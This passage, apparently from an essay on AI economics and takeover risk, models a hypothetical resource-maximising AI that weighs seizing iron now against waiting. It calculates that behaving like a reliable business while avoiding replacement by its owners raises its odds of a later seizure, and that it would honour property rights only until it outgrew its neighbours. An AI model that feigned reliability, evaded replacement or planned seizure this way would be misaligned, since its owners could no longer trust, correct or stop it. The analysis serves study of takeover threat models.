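Ordinary law enforcement works well in the first row, where a thief with a one in five chance of getting caught would do better not to steal the wire. In the last row, no police force could make the odds of success low enough to deter the agent. But an agent that acted immediately at such odds would almost certainly fail, and its owners would learn what kind of system they had built.

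A competent maximiser would see that waiting could improve its chances. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of seizing the iron today and would have a 40 per cent chance in ten years, when robots can run the mills. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that its owners replace it, it has a 74 per cent chance of lasting that long, so its overall chance of success if it waits is about 29 per cent. In the meantime it would behave like a reliable business, for example by paying its suppliers on time. If it instead expected rival AIs to reduce its chances, it would have a reason to act early, when it was weaker and people had a better chance of stopping it.

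Trading would serve the maximiser better than seizing for as long as it needed people's work, faced rivals that could retaliate, or could buy nearly as much steel as it could take. It might even want strong property rights while its neighbours were stronger, because those rights would protect its factories. Gans suggests that such rights could enforce themselves if AIs gained more from being protected by them than from breaking them. The maximiser would no longer need that protection if it became stronger than all its neighbours.
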